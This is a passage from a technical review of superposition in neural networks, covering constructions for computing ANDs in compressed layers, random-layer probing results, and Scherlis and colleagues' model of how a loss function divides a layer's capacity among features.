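Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly reaches their bound. It computes any ordered list of N′ ANDs with a fixed number of layers and on the order of √N′ · log N′ neurons in each, about √(log N′) times the lower bound. Both its inputs and outputs are in superposition, and the basic version allows at most two active inputs.

Each input feature is assigned a code, a random set of neurons with size on the order of log N′. The activations are the sum of the codes of the active features. To read a feature, the network averages the activations over the neurons in that feature's code. The average is close to 1 if the feature is active and close to 0 otherwise, because different codes share few neurons.

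Each AND also has its own random code. The network sends the readings of the AND's two inputs to every neuron in this code, where they add up to about 2 if both inputs are on, 1 if one is on and 0 if neither is. With a bias of −1 followed by a ReLU, these neurons become active only if both inputs are on. The network averages their outputs to obtain the AND and writes the result into a new code for the next layer. A cut-off at 1/2 then turns nearly correct values into exact zeros and ones.

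The network can read every input separately without N neurons. Reading the inputs and rewriting them are both linear steps, so their matrices multiply into a single D × D matrix, and the full list of readings never appears in the network. However, this means no ReLU can remove the errors in individual readings. These errors add up in the compressed vector, and the network needs a width of order √N′ · log N′ to keep the total below the cut-off.

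This method fails for inputs used in too many ANDs. An input used in k ANDs sends its value to about k log N′ neurons, so two unrelated such inputs share about (k log N′)²/D neurons by chance. These neurons give a false signal if both inputs are on. When D is √N′ · log N′ and k is N′^(1/4), the accidental overlap is about log N′ neurons, as many as in a genuine code. For a million ANDs, this happens when k is about 32.

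The network gives each input above this limit one larger random code and reads the AND of two such inputs from the neurons their codes share. There are fewer than 2N′^(3/4) such inputs, because each AND takes two inputs and N′ ANDs therefore have only 2N′ input slots. Pairs that combine a heavily used input with a less used one need a more complicated arrangement, including a gate that detects when two heavily used inputs are on together.

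Random codes can produce wrong answers, so the builder tests every pair of inputs and draws new codes if any pair fails. The finished network makes no errors, and its layers can feed further layers of the same kind. However, allowing more active inputs requires much wider layers. With s active inputs, the width grows by a factor of order s · 2^s · log N, and s · 2^s alone is 10,240 when s = 10.

### Random wiring for every pair

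*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler method to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, a task called Universal-AND. *Compressed Computation* (2025) explains that sparse inputs make this possible because they let a layer reuse the same weights for unrelated calculations.

Each neuron connects to each input with probability q. Every connection has weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1. A neuron's output is therefore one less than the number of active inputs it connects to, or zero if there are fewer than two. The readout for the AND of inputs i and j averages the outputs of all neurons that connect to both.

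Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs, of which three are active, and 10,000 neurons with q = 0.1. Each pair of inputs then shares about 100 neurons.

| State of the pair | Output of a neuron connected to both | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1, plus 1 if it connects to the third active input | 1.1 |
| One on | 1 for each of the other two active inputs it connects to | 0.2 |
| Neither on | Above 0 only if it connects to at least two of the three active inputs | 0.03 |

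A cut-off at 0.9 separates these cases. The reading is always at least 1 when both inputs are on. A false alarm with only one of the pair on would require the 100 or so shared neurons to have about 90 connections to the other two active inputs, when they normally have about 20. The probability that a random wiring ever produces an error, summed over every pair and every set of three active inputs, is below one in a billion. The 10,000 neurons compute what would take 499,500 neurons with one per pair.

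False alarms become more common as more inputs are active. If s inputs are active and only one of them belongs to the pair, the average reading is (s − 1)q. With 11 active inputs and q = 0.1, this average is 1, which is also the reading when both inputs in the pair are active and no others are, so no fixed cut-off can separate the two cases.

These averages do not depend on the number of inputs. The number matters only because more inputs create more chances of an unlucky wiring, and that risk falls exponentially as the pairs share more neurons. By the same calculation, about 12,000 neurons are enough for a million inputs if three are active.

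For a fixed s and a permitted reading error ε, Hänni and colleagues give a width of order log⁸ N/ε². This width grows very slowly with N, but the formula is of little practical use because log₂⁸ N is about 25 billion for a million inputs, according to Shi and colleagues.

The layer described so far receives each input separately. If the inputs are in superposition, each neuron has to combine readings of about qN features from a compressed vector, and every reading contains some interference. For this case, the theorem in Hänni and colleagues' paper gives a width of about √N, while its abstract gives about N^(2/3), both up to logarithmic factors.

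A rough estimate supports the larger figure for this wiring. Each reading has an error of about √(s/D). The proof sets q close to 1/√D, so a neuron adds up about N/√D readings. If their errors have random signs, the total error is about √(sN)/D^(3/4). For a fixed s, this is small only when D is well above N^(2/3).

### Why the two results agree

Random wiring seems to break the lower bound. A million inputs have about 500 billion pairs. Under the bound, computing that many ordered ANDs with one matrix of 8-bit weights requires about 1.5 million neurons, but the random wiring needed only 12,000.

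The results concern different tasks. Computing every AND is one fixed function, so the weights do not have to specify a choice. The lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to produce any list of ANDs in any order. With random wiring, the readouts encode this choice. Each AND has its own readout of D numbers, which do not count toward the layer's width. If a later layer must receive a million chosen ANDs in compressed form, the readouts and the compression combine into one D × D matrix, which must hold the 18.5 million bits.

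Shi and colleagues note that an approximate answer with an error below 1/2 becomes exact after a cut-off. They therefore reject the alternative explanation that the difference arises because Adler and Shavit require exact answers while Hänni and colleagues allow approximate ones.

### Untrained layers and probes

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a layer with random Gaussian weights and no biases makes the AND of every pair of input features readable. To read the AND of features i and j, the readout adds the outputs of neurons whose weights from i and j have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs.

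Suppose only i and j are active and the weights have variance 1. The average output is 0.80 in same-sign neurons, where the two weights reinforce each other, and 0.33 in opposite-sign neurons, where they partly cancel. The difference between these averages signals the AND. If only i is on, the sign of j's weight has no effect, so both averages are 0.40 and the difference is zero. Other active inputs add noise, which averages out over many neurons. For a fixed s, a width of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, keeps the error below ε.

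The method also works for inputs in superposition, even if the number of features is a large fixed power of the width. A random neuron receives contributions only from the directions of active features, so it avoids the errors that accumulate when a neuron combines separate readings of many features.

This affects how researchers should interpret probes, which are linear maps fitted to a layer's activations to test whether the layer represents some property. A suitable probe can find the AND of any two inputs even in a random layer, which has learned nothing. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Marks, in 2024, could detect the XOR of arbitrary pairs of concepts in language models. The XOR of two features x and y is 1 if exactly one of them is on, so it equals x + y minus twice their AND.

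Shi and colleagues conclude that a successful probe may be weak evidence that a model uses a concept, even if the probe's direction explains 80% of the variance. They extend this caution to the features that sparse autoencoders find. However, the theorem proves only that a suitable readout exists, and they note that it does not guarantee that a probe fitted to limited data would find it. Stronger evidence that a network uses a feature comes from changing the feature and measuring the effect on the output.

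### Correcting errors between layers

If a network feeds approximate ANDs into another layer, the errors can grow exponentially with depth. Even if a hyperplane separates the inputs for which a feature is on from those for which it is off, inputs on both sides can lie arbitrarily close to it, and a layer with finite weights cannot always pull them apart. Hänni and colleagues give an example of two linearly separable features whose AND remains inseparable after any single layer.

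Their solution is to insert a correction layer after each layer that computes ANDs. It uses a rounding function made of ReLUs:

3 · ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 · ReLU(x − 2/3).

This function returns 0 for any x below 1/3 and 1 for any x above 2/3. Adding several of these steps gives a staircase function that rounds x to an integer from −2 to 2.

The correction layer gives each feature a new code, with values of +1 or −1 on a random set of neurons. It writes the codes of the features that appear to be on and then rounds each neuron's value. If the errors arriving at a neuron add up to less than 1/3, rounding removes them completely. Some error remains because the new codes overlap, and because a neuron's value can go beyond ±2 when three or more active features share it. This new error does not depend on how much error the layer removed, so errors no longer build up with depth.

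Each neuron combines the readings of many features, so the total error stays below 1/3 only if N is at most about D^1.5. Hänni and colleagues study circuits of AND and similar gates that are N gates wide, with at most s gates active at each step. They state that a network of width about N^(2/3) · s², up to logarithmic factors, can emulate such a circuit using twice as many layers, on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

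The paper's main text only sketches the proofs of these claims. Its appendix works out the random-layer result in detail but only sketches the proof of the theorem on deep circuits, and parts of the supporting material are unfinished notes. Adler and Shavit's fuller proofs are therefore stronger evidence that a network can chain such computations, although the network width they require grows exponentially with the number of active inputs.

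Hänni and colleagues also mention weak evidence of error correction in a real network. Heimersheim and Mendel found in 2023 that the output of a small GPT-2 model hardly changes when its activations move a little, as one would expect if later layers were removing small errors.

### Exact constants for reading ANDs

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates exact constants for a related problem. A vector of width D stores N on-off features along random Gaussian directions, and a random set of s features is active. For each pair of features, a separate unit projects the vector onto the sum of their two directions and reports that both are active (their AND) if the result is above a cut-off set by the unit's bias. Because D doesn't count these units, the constants measure how much interference the readings can tolerate, not how many neurons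 the computation could save.

Without interference, the projection would equal the number of features in the pair that are on, which is 0, 1 or 2. Interference adds an error with a typical size of √(2s/D). If the cut-off is 3/2, a pair with one feature on gives a false alarm when its error exceeds 1/2, which has probability about e^(−D/(16s)). About sN pairs have one feature on, so when log s is small compared with log N, the expected number of false alarms goes to zero once D exceeds 16 · s · log N.

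Reliability, a less demanding criterion, requires every output to be correct with probability close to one. It needs half the width, 8 · s · log N, because the pairs share features and their errors tend to occur together. When one feature of a pair is on, the pair's error is the sum of the errors in reading its active and inactive features. There are so many inactive features that a few have unusually large reading errors on almost every input, up to about √(2s log N/D), while the few active features rarely do. False alarms on a typical input therefore depend mainly on the largest inactive error, which stays below 1/2 once D exceeds 8 · s · log N.

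On rare inputs, an active feature also has a large error, which causes false alarms with many inactive features at once. If D = 12 · s · log N, and ignoring slowly varying factors, a given active feature has an error above 1/4 with a probability of about N^(−0.375). When this happens, about N^0.625 inactive features also have errors above 1/4, and each produces a false alarm. The expected number of errors therefore grows at least as fast as the product, N^0.25, even though the probability of any error goes to zero. Because of these rare bursts, keeping the expected number of errors low can require more width than making any error unlikely.

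Raising the cut-off from 3/2 towards 2 reduces the required width further, because there are about sN opportunities for a false alarm but only about s²/2 for a missed AND. In the limit, this doubles the error that a pair with one feature on can tolerate. The required width is inversely proportional to the square of that error, so it falls by a factor of four.

The next table gives the constants that multiply s · log N. The last column comes from the same paper's formulas for N = s⁴, which is about a trillion features if 1,024 are active.

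| Criterion | Cut-off | log s much smaller than log N | N = s⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors go to zero | 3/2 | 16 | 20 |
| All outputs probably correct | 3/2 | 8 | 18 |
| Expected errors go to zero | Best choice | 4 | 13.3 |
| All outputs probably correct | Best choice | 2 | 12.5 |

The constants 16, 8, 4 and 2 describe an extreme limit. When N = s⁴, the criterion makes little difference and the cut-off matters more. In simulations with 1,024 active features and N = s⁴, the width was set 35% above the threshold for the best cut-off. A cut-off close to the best gave entirely correct outputs in 3,984 of 4,096 trials, while a cut-off of 3/2 did so in only two.

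The two criteria differ clearly only for extremely large numbers of features. With N = s⁶⁴ and a cut-off of 3/2, Li and colleagues found a width at which all 4,096 simulated trials were free of errors, although the calculated expected number of errors was 2.8 × 10¹⁹.

All these constants assume that the active features are chosen at random. If someone who knows the directions chooses them instead, the required width with a cut-off of 3/2 rises to the order of s² log N, the same growth as for linear readouts that have to work on every input.

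Reading every individual feature takes less width than reading every AND. When N = s⁴, with the best cut-off, the constant is 4.5 for features and 12.5 for ANDs. A network could therefore store a shorter vector by recovering the features before combining them, but it would need a separate unit for each feature.

Computing every AND also makes the outputs less sparse than the inputs. Ten active features produce 45 active ANDs and 100 produce 4,950, so a later layer that stores all the results has much more interference.

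## How a loss function divides capacity among features

Representing some features lowers a network's loss much more than representing others. Scherlis and colleagues calculate how a network with the lowest possible loss would divide a layer's limited dimensions among features. In the model they solve, the most important features get a whole dimension each and the least important get none. The features in between share dimensions, but only if the features are sparse enough.

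### A feature's share of a dimension

Feature capacity compares the strength of the signal in a feature's reading with the strength of the whole reading, which also contains interference from the other features:

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σ_j (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The signal's coefficient is |wᵢ|², and the numerator is the square of that coefficient. The sum in the denominator includes j = i, so it equals the numerator plus the squared overlaps with all the other features. Capacity therefore falls from 1 towards 0 as those overlaps grow. An ignored feature has a direction of length zero, which makes the formula 0/0, so Scherlis and colleagues set its capacity to 0. Shi and colleagues show that capacity is the same quantity that Elhage and colleagues called a feature's dimensionality.

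If three features have directions of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart, the squared overlap between any two is 1/4, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions in the plane.

Capacity depends on the features' lengths as well as the angles between them. If two features point in opposite directions along one dimension with squared lengths 3 and 1, their capacities are 9/(9 + 3) = 3/4 and 1/(1 + 3) = 1/4. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) make this easier to see by expressing capacity as a feature's own squared length divided by the total squared length that all features have along its direction. Rotating all the directions together, or stretching them all by the same factor, doesn't change the capacities.

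If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a feature's capacity Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between xᵢ and its reading, which is the fraction of the feature's variance that a suitably scaled reading explains. In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, each has a capacity of 1/2, and the best linear readout explains half the variance. When 10,000 features share 1,000 dimensions in a tight frame, each has a capacity of 0.1. The unscaled reading has an R² of −8, and multiplying it by 0.1 raises the R² to 0.1.

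### Why the capacities add up to at most D

The proof starts by listing each feature's overlaps with all N features:

gᵢ = (wᵢ · w₁, …, wᵢ · w_N)

The i-th entry of the list gᵢ is |wᵢ|², and the squared length of gᵢ is the denominator of Cᵢ. The capacity Cᵢ is therefore the squared cosine of the angle between gᵢ and the i-th coordinate axis in N-dimensional space.

Each of the N lists is a linear function of a vector with D coordinates, so the lists all lie in a subspace of at most D dimensions. The vector in that subspace closest in angle to axis i is the axis's projection onto the subspace, and the squared cosine of the angle between them is the projection's squared length. Cᵢ therefore can't exceed that squared length. The squared lengths for all N axes add up to the dimension of the subspace, so the capacities add up to at most D.

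The capacities of a layer's features can add up to less than D, the layer's number of dimensions. For example, two features in a plane with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.6, so each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.6²), or about 0.74. Their total is about 1.47, which is less than 2. The total reaches D only if the features divide into groups at right angles to one another and each group is a tight frame in its own subspace.

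Scherlis and colleagues also prove that a layer can achieve any list of capacities between 0 and 1 that adds up to D. If a set of directions achieves one list, a rotation can split any capacity in it into two smaller ones with the same total. The set also has a complement in N − D dimensions, with capacities 1 − Cᵢ. Any list of two or more capacities either contains two that add up to at most 1 or has a complement that does. Merging such a pair shortens the list, and repeating this eventually leaves a single entry, which is easy to achieve.

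### Spending the budget

Capacities don't fully determine the weights, because many sets of directions have the same capacities. For each list of capacities, let L be the lowest loss that any set of directions with those capacities can reach. The marginal benefit of feature i is −∂L/∂Cᵢ, the rate at which the loss falls as the feature gets more capacity.

The allocation rule assumes that giving a feature more capacity never increases the loss, and that the layer can achieve every division of its capacity among features. The first assumption means that the best network uses all D dimensions.

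Suppose the network moves a small amount of capacity ε from feature j to feature i. The loss changes by about ε × (marginal benefit of j − marginal benefit of i). If both capacities are strictly between 0 and 1, the network could move capacity in either direction, so at the optimum the two marginal benefits must be equal. All features with fractional capacity therefore have the same marginal benefit, t. A feature can have no capacity at the optimum only if its marginal benefit is at most t, since otherwise giving it some capacity from another feature would lower the loss. Similarly, a feature can have a full dimension only if its marginal benefit there is at least t.

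Elhage and colleagues had noticed that many features in their trained models had a capacity very close to 0 or 1. The rule explains this pattern. A feature's capacity can't go below 0 or above 1, so it stays at one of these limits over a wide range of importances.

### Increasing and diminishing returns

Equal marginal benefits are necessary for sharing but don't guarantee that sharing is best. Suppose two identical features share one dimension, and each lowers the loss by the square root of its capacity. Giving each half a dimension lowers the loss by 2 × √0.5 ≈ 1.41, while giving one feature the whole dimension lowers it by only 1. Returns are diminishing here, since each increase in a feature's capacity lowers the loss by less than the previous one.

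If the reduction is instead the square of the capacity, an equal split lowers the loss by 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and giving everything to one feature again lowers it by 1. The equal split is the worst division, even though the marginal benefits are equal there. Returns are increasing, so moving a little capacity to one feature raises the benefit of moving more, and the transfers continue until one feature has nothing or the other has a full dimension.

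The same argument applies to any number of features, as long as the benefit of capacity for one doesn't depend on how much the others have. With increasing returns, no two features can both have fractional capacity at the optimum. Exactly one feature can't have fractional capacity either, because the total capacity, D, is a whole number. So every feature is either ignored or given its own dimension, and superposition doesn't occur.

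### A network of squaring neurons

Whether returns increase or diminish depends on the loss and the data. Scherlis and colleagues work this out for a network whose neurons square their inputs. The features x₁, …, x_N are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the network has to predict a single number:

y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + … + v_N x_N²

Here vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each of the D neurons computes a weighted sum of the features and squares it. The network's output is the sum of these squares plus a constant. The network could compute y exactly with N neurons, one for each feature, but some error is unavoidable with fewer.

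When two features share a neuron, squaring their sum produces the two terms the network needs and one it doesn't:

(x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂

The product term is zero unless both features are active, so it rarely causes error if the features are sparse. For general directions wᵢ, the coefficient of xᵢ² in the output is |wᵢ|², which should equal vᵢ, and each pair of features adds an unwanted term 2(wᵢ · wⱼ)xᵢxⱼ.

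The expected squared error has a simple form because the errors in the squares and the unwanted products are all uncorrelated, and the best constant removes the average error. The variance of xᵢ² is κ − 1, where κ is the kurtosis of the features, and the variance of xᵢxⱼ is 1. Adding up the contributions gives:

E[L] = (κ − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The first sum measures how badly the network reproduces the correlations in the data between y and the squares of the features. The second measures "hallucinated correlations", Scherlis and colleagues' term for correlations between the network's output and feature products that are uncorrelated with y. A network that represents more features than it has neurons lowers the first sum but raises the second.

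Kurtosis determines how heavily the loss weights errors in the coefficients of squared features relative to errors from products of different features. A sparse feature with variance 1 must have large values on the few occasions when it is active. Its square is then highly variable, so an error in its coefficient adds a lot to the loss. The product of two such features still has a variance of 1, because the two are rarely active together, which offsets the product's large values when they are.

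### From the loss to the capacities

By the definition of capacity, the squared overlaps of feature i with all the others add up to |wᵢ|⁴(1/Cᵢ − 1). Writing nᵢ for the squared length |wᵢ|², the contribution of feature i to the loss is:

(κ − 1)(nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2nᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1)

This depends only on the feature's own length and capacity, however many other features there are and however they are arranged. For a given capacity, the best squared length is

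nᵢ = (κ − 1)vᵢCᵢ / (2 + (κ − 3)Cᵢ)

Substituting it into the contribution and differentiating with respect to Cᵢ gives the marginal benefit:

2 · [(κ − 1)vᵢ / (2 + (κ − 3)Cᵢ)]²

In the formula for marginal benefit, capacity appears only in the denominator, multiplied by κ − 3. If κ is above 3, the denominator grows with capacity, so returns diminish and it can be optimal for features to share dimensions. If κ is below 3, returns increase, and the D most important features get a dimension each. If κ is exactly 3, the marginal benefit is 2vᵢ² at every capacity.

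The threshold can also be seen in the weights of the loss's two sums, which are κ − 1 and 2. When κ is 3, the weights are equal, and the loss is twice the total squared difference between the N × N matrix of overlaps and a diagonal matrix of the importances. The matrix of overlaps has rank at most D, and the best approximation of that rank keeps the D largest importances and drops the rest. The loss penalises wrong coefficients heavily enough to make some unwanted products worth accepting only when κ exceeds 3.

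When κ is above 3, the marginal benefits of two sharing features are equal if the expression in square brackets has the same value for both. Scherlis and colleagues call this value λ. Solving for capacity gives:

Cᵢ = ((κ − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2) / (κ − 3), clipped to the range 0 to 1

The capacities must add up to D, which determines λ. The common marginal benefit t is 2λ², although the paper also uses λ for t in its general derivation. A feature gets a whole dimension if its importance is at least λ and no capacity if its importance is at most 2λ/(κ − 1).

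This derivation finds the true optimum even though it chooses lengths and capacities independently, which real directions don't always allow. Every real set of directions satisfies the loss formula and the limit on total capacity, so none can have a loss below the calculated minimum. Some set of directions also reaches that minimum. At the calculated optimum, the squared length of each sharing feature is λCᵢ, proportional to its capacity. A tight frame has this property, and the proof that every list of capacities is achievable provides one.

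### Sparsity and kurtosis

For a feature that is active with probability p and whose active values are spread uniformly between −a and a, the variance is pa²/3. A variance of 1 requires a² = 3/p. The kurtosis then equals the fourth moment, pa⁴/5 = 9/(5p), so it grows as the feature becomes sparser and exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6.

This threshold depends on how the active values are distributed. If they are always +b or −b for some fixed b, the kurtosis is 1/p, and sharing requires p below 1/3. If they are Gaussian, the kurtosis is 3/p, so any sparsity is enough. A feature that is never inactive can also have a high kurtosis. For example, the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, has a kurtosis of 6. In this model, sparsity encourages sharing only because it raises the kurtosis.

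The next table compares two ways of fitting six equally important features, with v = 1, into three dimensions. In the first, three features have a dimension each and the other three have no capacity. In the second, all six have a capacity of 1/2.

| p | κ | Loss with three features ignored | Loss with equal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 51 | 10.7 |

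When the features are always active, sharing raises the loss by about 40%. At p = 0.1, it reduces the loss by almost a factor of five. One way to share equally is to put two features in each neuron, so that the first neuron's squared output is 0.89(x₁ + x₂)². When either feature is active, it is nearly always the only one, and the output is then about 11% too small. The shorter directions that cause this error still lower the total loss, because they also shrink the unwanted x₁x₂ term, which accounts for about 90% of the loss that remains.

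### Dividing three dimensions among six features

When importances differ, some features can have their own dimension while others share or get nothing. With κ = 18 and three dimensions, the formula gives the following allocation for six features whose importances range from 4 to 0.1:

| Importance | Capacity | Marginal benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 4.0 |
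| 0.25 | 0.07 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.4 |

Extra capacity would still lower the loss more for the first two features than for the three that share, but the first two already have a whole dimension each. The last feature has no capacity because even a small amount would lower the loss less than the same amount does elsewhere. The remaining three features share one dimension, so the neuron that represents it has to respond to all three.

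In a simpler case, five features have importance 1 and only the sixth feature's importance varies. If it is also 1, every feature has a capacity of 0.5. Raising it to 1.5 multiplies the sixth feature's marginal benefit at that capacity by 1.5², from 6.4 to 14.4. Capacity therefore moves from the other five features to the sixth until all six marginal benefits are about 7.5. The sixth feature then has a capacity of about 0.74 and the others about 0.45 each.

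The sixth feature's capacity reaches 1 when its importance is about 2.1. Increasing its importance further doesn't change the allocation, and the other five features share the remaining two dimensions, with a capacity of 0.4 each. If its importance is below about 0.18, the sixth feature gets no capacity and the other five get 0.6 each.

### The phase diagram

Repeating this calculation for different sparsities gives a map of when a feature is ignored, shares or has its own dimension. Scherlis and colleagues call this a phase diagram. One axis is the importance of the odd feature relative to the rest, and the other is sparsity. For N features in D dimensions, with κ above 3, the odd feature gets no capacity if its importance is at most

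2(N − 1) / ((κ − 3)D + 2(N − 1))

and a whole dimension if its importance is at least

(κ − 1)(N − 1) / ((κ − 3)(D − 1) + 2(N − 1))

For six features in three dimensions, the boundaries are as follows:

| p | κ | Ignored below | Own dimension above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.018 | 2.46 |

For dense features, the map has only two regions, and the odd feature jumps from no capacity to a whole dimension as its importance passes 1. Once κ exceeds 3, a third region opens between them, where the odd feature's capacity rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its importance increases. This region widens as the features become sparser. Its lower boundary falls towards zero in proportion to 1/κ, so when features are very sparse, the odd feature gets some capacity unless its importance is close to zero. The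 upper boundary never exceeds (N − 1)/(D − 1), or 2.5 in this example. If the odd feature's importance is above that limit, it gets its own dimension however sparse the features are.

The three regions meet at a critical point, where κ is 3 and all the importances are equal. Every feature then has the same constant marginal benefit, so moving capacity between features does not change the loss. Any allocation that uses the full budget is optimal, and a given feature could be ignored, share a dimension, or have its own.

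Scherlis and colleagues compare the map to that of a physical system in which a line of abrupt changes ends at a critical point, beyond which changes are gradual. They note that the comparison fails in some respects, since the marginal benefit follows different formulas in different regions, with kinks at the boundaries. They also don't know whether anything corresponds to the critical exponents that physicists use to describe behaviour near such points. Elhage and colleagues had already found the same three outcomes, though with different boundaries, in their ReLU autoencoder, a network that compresses features and then reconstructs them.

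### Rare features and other benefit curves

The formula for the loss also works if each feature has its own kurtosis. Suppose six features all have importance 1, three with p = 0.1 and three with p = 0.01. In three dimensions, the common features then have a capacity of 0.47 each and the rare ones 0.53. This difference doesn't show the effect of rarity alone, because the model holds the variance of each feature at 1, which means a rarer feature must be stronger when it is active.

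If the rare features are instead only as strong as the common ones when active, and their squares have the same coefficient in the target, their variance is a tenth as large. Rescaling them to variance 1 reduces their importance to 0.1. The common features then have a capacity of 0.92 each and the rare ones 0.08. Rarity therefore reduces how much sharing between features adds to the loss, but it usually also makes each feature matter less to the loss.

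*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) also uses a budget, but with a different benefit curve. A feature of importance w contributes w · log(1 + s) if the network isolates it from the others by an amount s, and the total isolation is at most proportional to the number of neurons. Setting the marginal benefit, w/(1 + s), equal to a common threshold t gives s = w/t − 1, or zero if this is negative. As in the quadratic model, a sharing feature's allocation is a multiple of its importance minus a constant. The paper assumes diminishing returns by using a logarithm, whereas Scherlis and colleagues derive them from the kurtosis.

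Whether identical features receive equal capacity depends on the model. The quadratic model gives each one a capacity of D/N whenever κ is above 3, even in a very narrow layer. In the ReLU autoencoder, however, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) found in *Emergent phases of superposition* that identical features split into a represented group and an ignored group if the layer is too narrow. One would expect this split if the first small amount of capacity given to a feature reduced the loss only slightly, and returns diminished only later.

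### Another definition of capacity

The marginal-benefit rule works for any measure of capacity, as long as more capacity never increases the loss and the layer can achieve every division of the budget. Scherlis and colleagues give one alternative measure, which first rotates and stretches the layer's space until the feature directions form a tight frame with WWᵀ = I, where the columns of W are the transformed directions. A feature's capacity is then the squared length of its direction in the new space.

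They suspected, but did not check, that this corresponds to using the best linear readout instead of reading each feature along its own direction. This is true for uncorrelated features with equal variance, because the standard regression formula for the fraction of a feature's variance that the best linear readout explains is wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ, which is the squared length after stretching.

With this definition, the capacities add up to D whenever the directions span the layer, even if they overlap. The directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) now have a capacity of 1 each instead of 0.74, which makes sense because suitable readouts recover both features exactly. However, the new measure can change abruptly. Two identical directions in a plane have a capacity of 1/2 each, but tilting one even slightly raises both to 1, although separating the features then requires very long readout vectors. Under the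 original definition, both capacities would stay close to 1/2.

At the optimum of the quadratic model, the original capacities also add up to D, and the two definitions agree. Scherlis and colleagues do not settle which definition is more useful in realistic networks.

### Limits of the model

The calculation assumes independent features. If two features are never active together, their product is always zero, so an overlap between them adds no unwanted term to the output of the quadratic model, but the overlap is still treated as interference in the definition of capacity.

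The model also has only one layer of neurons and a single output. Each neuron squares its pre-activation, and the output is the sum of these squares plus a constant. The sum is the squared length of the pre-activation vector, so rotating that vector doesn't change the output. The network therefore works equally well if a rotation spreads a feature with a whole dimension over several neurons. A capacity of 1 means that some rotation would give the feature its own neuron, but the loss doesn't favour that rotation. The model therefore explains why features share dimensions more directly than it explains which neurons are polysemantic.

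Applying the framework to a real network is harder because the features are unknown. In an online discussion of the paper, its authors said that the approach should work one layer at a time if the layer's features are known, because their marginal benefits can then be calculated, but they saw identifying the features as the main obstacle. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) raises a similar objection to using the measure to judge feature quality, since researchers generally can't check the result against the relevant features of the input.

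One reader suggested finding features by searching for the directions with extreme marginal benefits. The authors thought this worth trying but expected a problem even in networks with known features. Marginal benefit is not linear in a feature's direction, so a mixture of several features can have a higher marginal benefit than any real feature. The search might then return a mixture instead of the individual features.

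The same reader asked whether changing the loss so that returns no longer diminish would remove polysemantic neurons. The authors agreed that increasing returns lead to monosemantic representations, but they had no general way to define capacity across architectures and loss functions, so they couldn't say how to build such a loss. They also suspected that sparsity and diminishing returns are fundamentally connected, because sparser features led to more sharing in every small model they trained. They had proved the connection only for the quadratic model, and they expected large networks to be much messier.

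Studies of trained networks have so far measured different quantities. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), for example, uses the activity of a sparse autoencoder to estimate how many features a layer effectively represents. This estimate is a total for the layer, not each feature's share, and it depends on how well the autoencoder has found the features.

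## How small trained models arrange features in limited space

The previous section gave the best division of capacity for a network of squaring neurons. To study how training divides capacity, researchers often use the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, which is trained to compress N feature values into D numbers and reconstruct all N from them.

### The ReLU autoencoder

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions w₁, …, w_N. The network uses the same matrix to compress and to reconstruct:

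h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

To compute output x′ᵢ, the model projects h onto wᵢ, adds a bias bᵢ, and applies a ReLU. The loss is the sum of the squared errors (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², each weighted by the feature's importance vᵢ. In the basic data, each feature is independently active with probability p, and active features take values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity, importances, numbers of features and dimensions, and correlations between features.

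In one experiment, a small network had to store 20 features in five dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. Without the ReLU, the network always gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when the features were dense. As they became sparser, it began to store the less important ones in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and eventually no feature had a dimension to itself. The pattern was much the same for 80 features in 20 dimensions.

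The ReLU makes the difference because it removes negative interference. Suppose only feature i is active, with a value of 1. The loss on this input is:

vᵢ(1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ_{j≠i} vⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)²

With a ReLU and zero bias, a negative overlap adds nothing to the second term. A negative bias also cancels small positive overlaps, but it lowers the active feature's output, and the network compensates with slightly longer directions. Without the ReLU, positive and negative overlaps of the same size add equally to the second term.

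### Own dimension, shared or dropped

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent two features in one dimension. One feature had an importance of 1, and the other, called the "extra" feature, had an importance that ranged from 0.1 to 10. They trained ten networks for each combination of importance and sparsity, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The extra feature either got the whole dimension, shared it with the other feature or was not represented.

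They also compared these results with the calculated losses of three codes: storing only the first feature, storing only the extra one, or storing x₁ − x₂. A simplified version of the calculation shows where the boundaries lie. Dropping the extra feature and reporting its average costs its importance times its variance, v(p/3 − p²/4). The shared code makes errors only when both features are active, in which case each reading is too low by the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller value is 1/6, so the shared code costs p²(1 + v)/6. Comparing the losses gives these boundaries:

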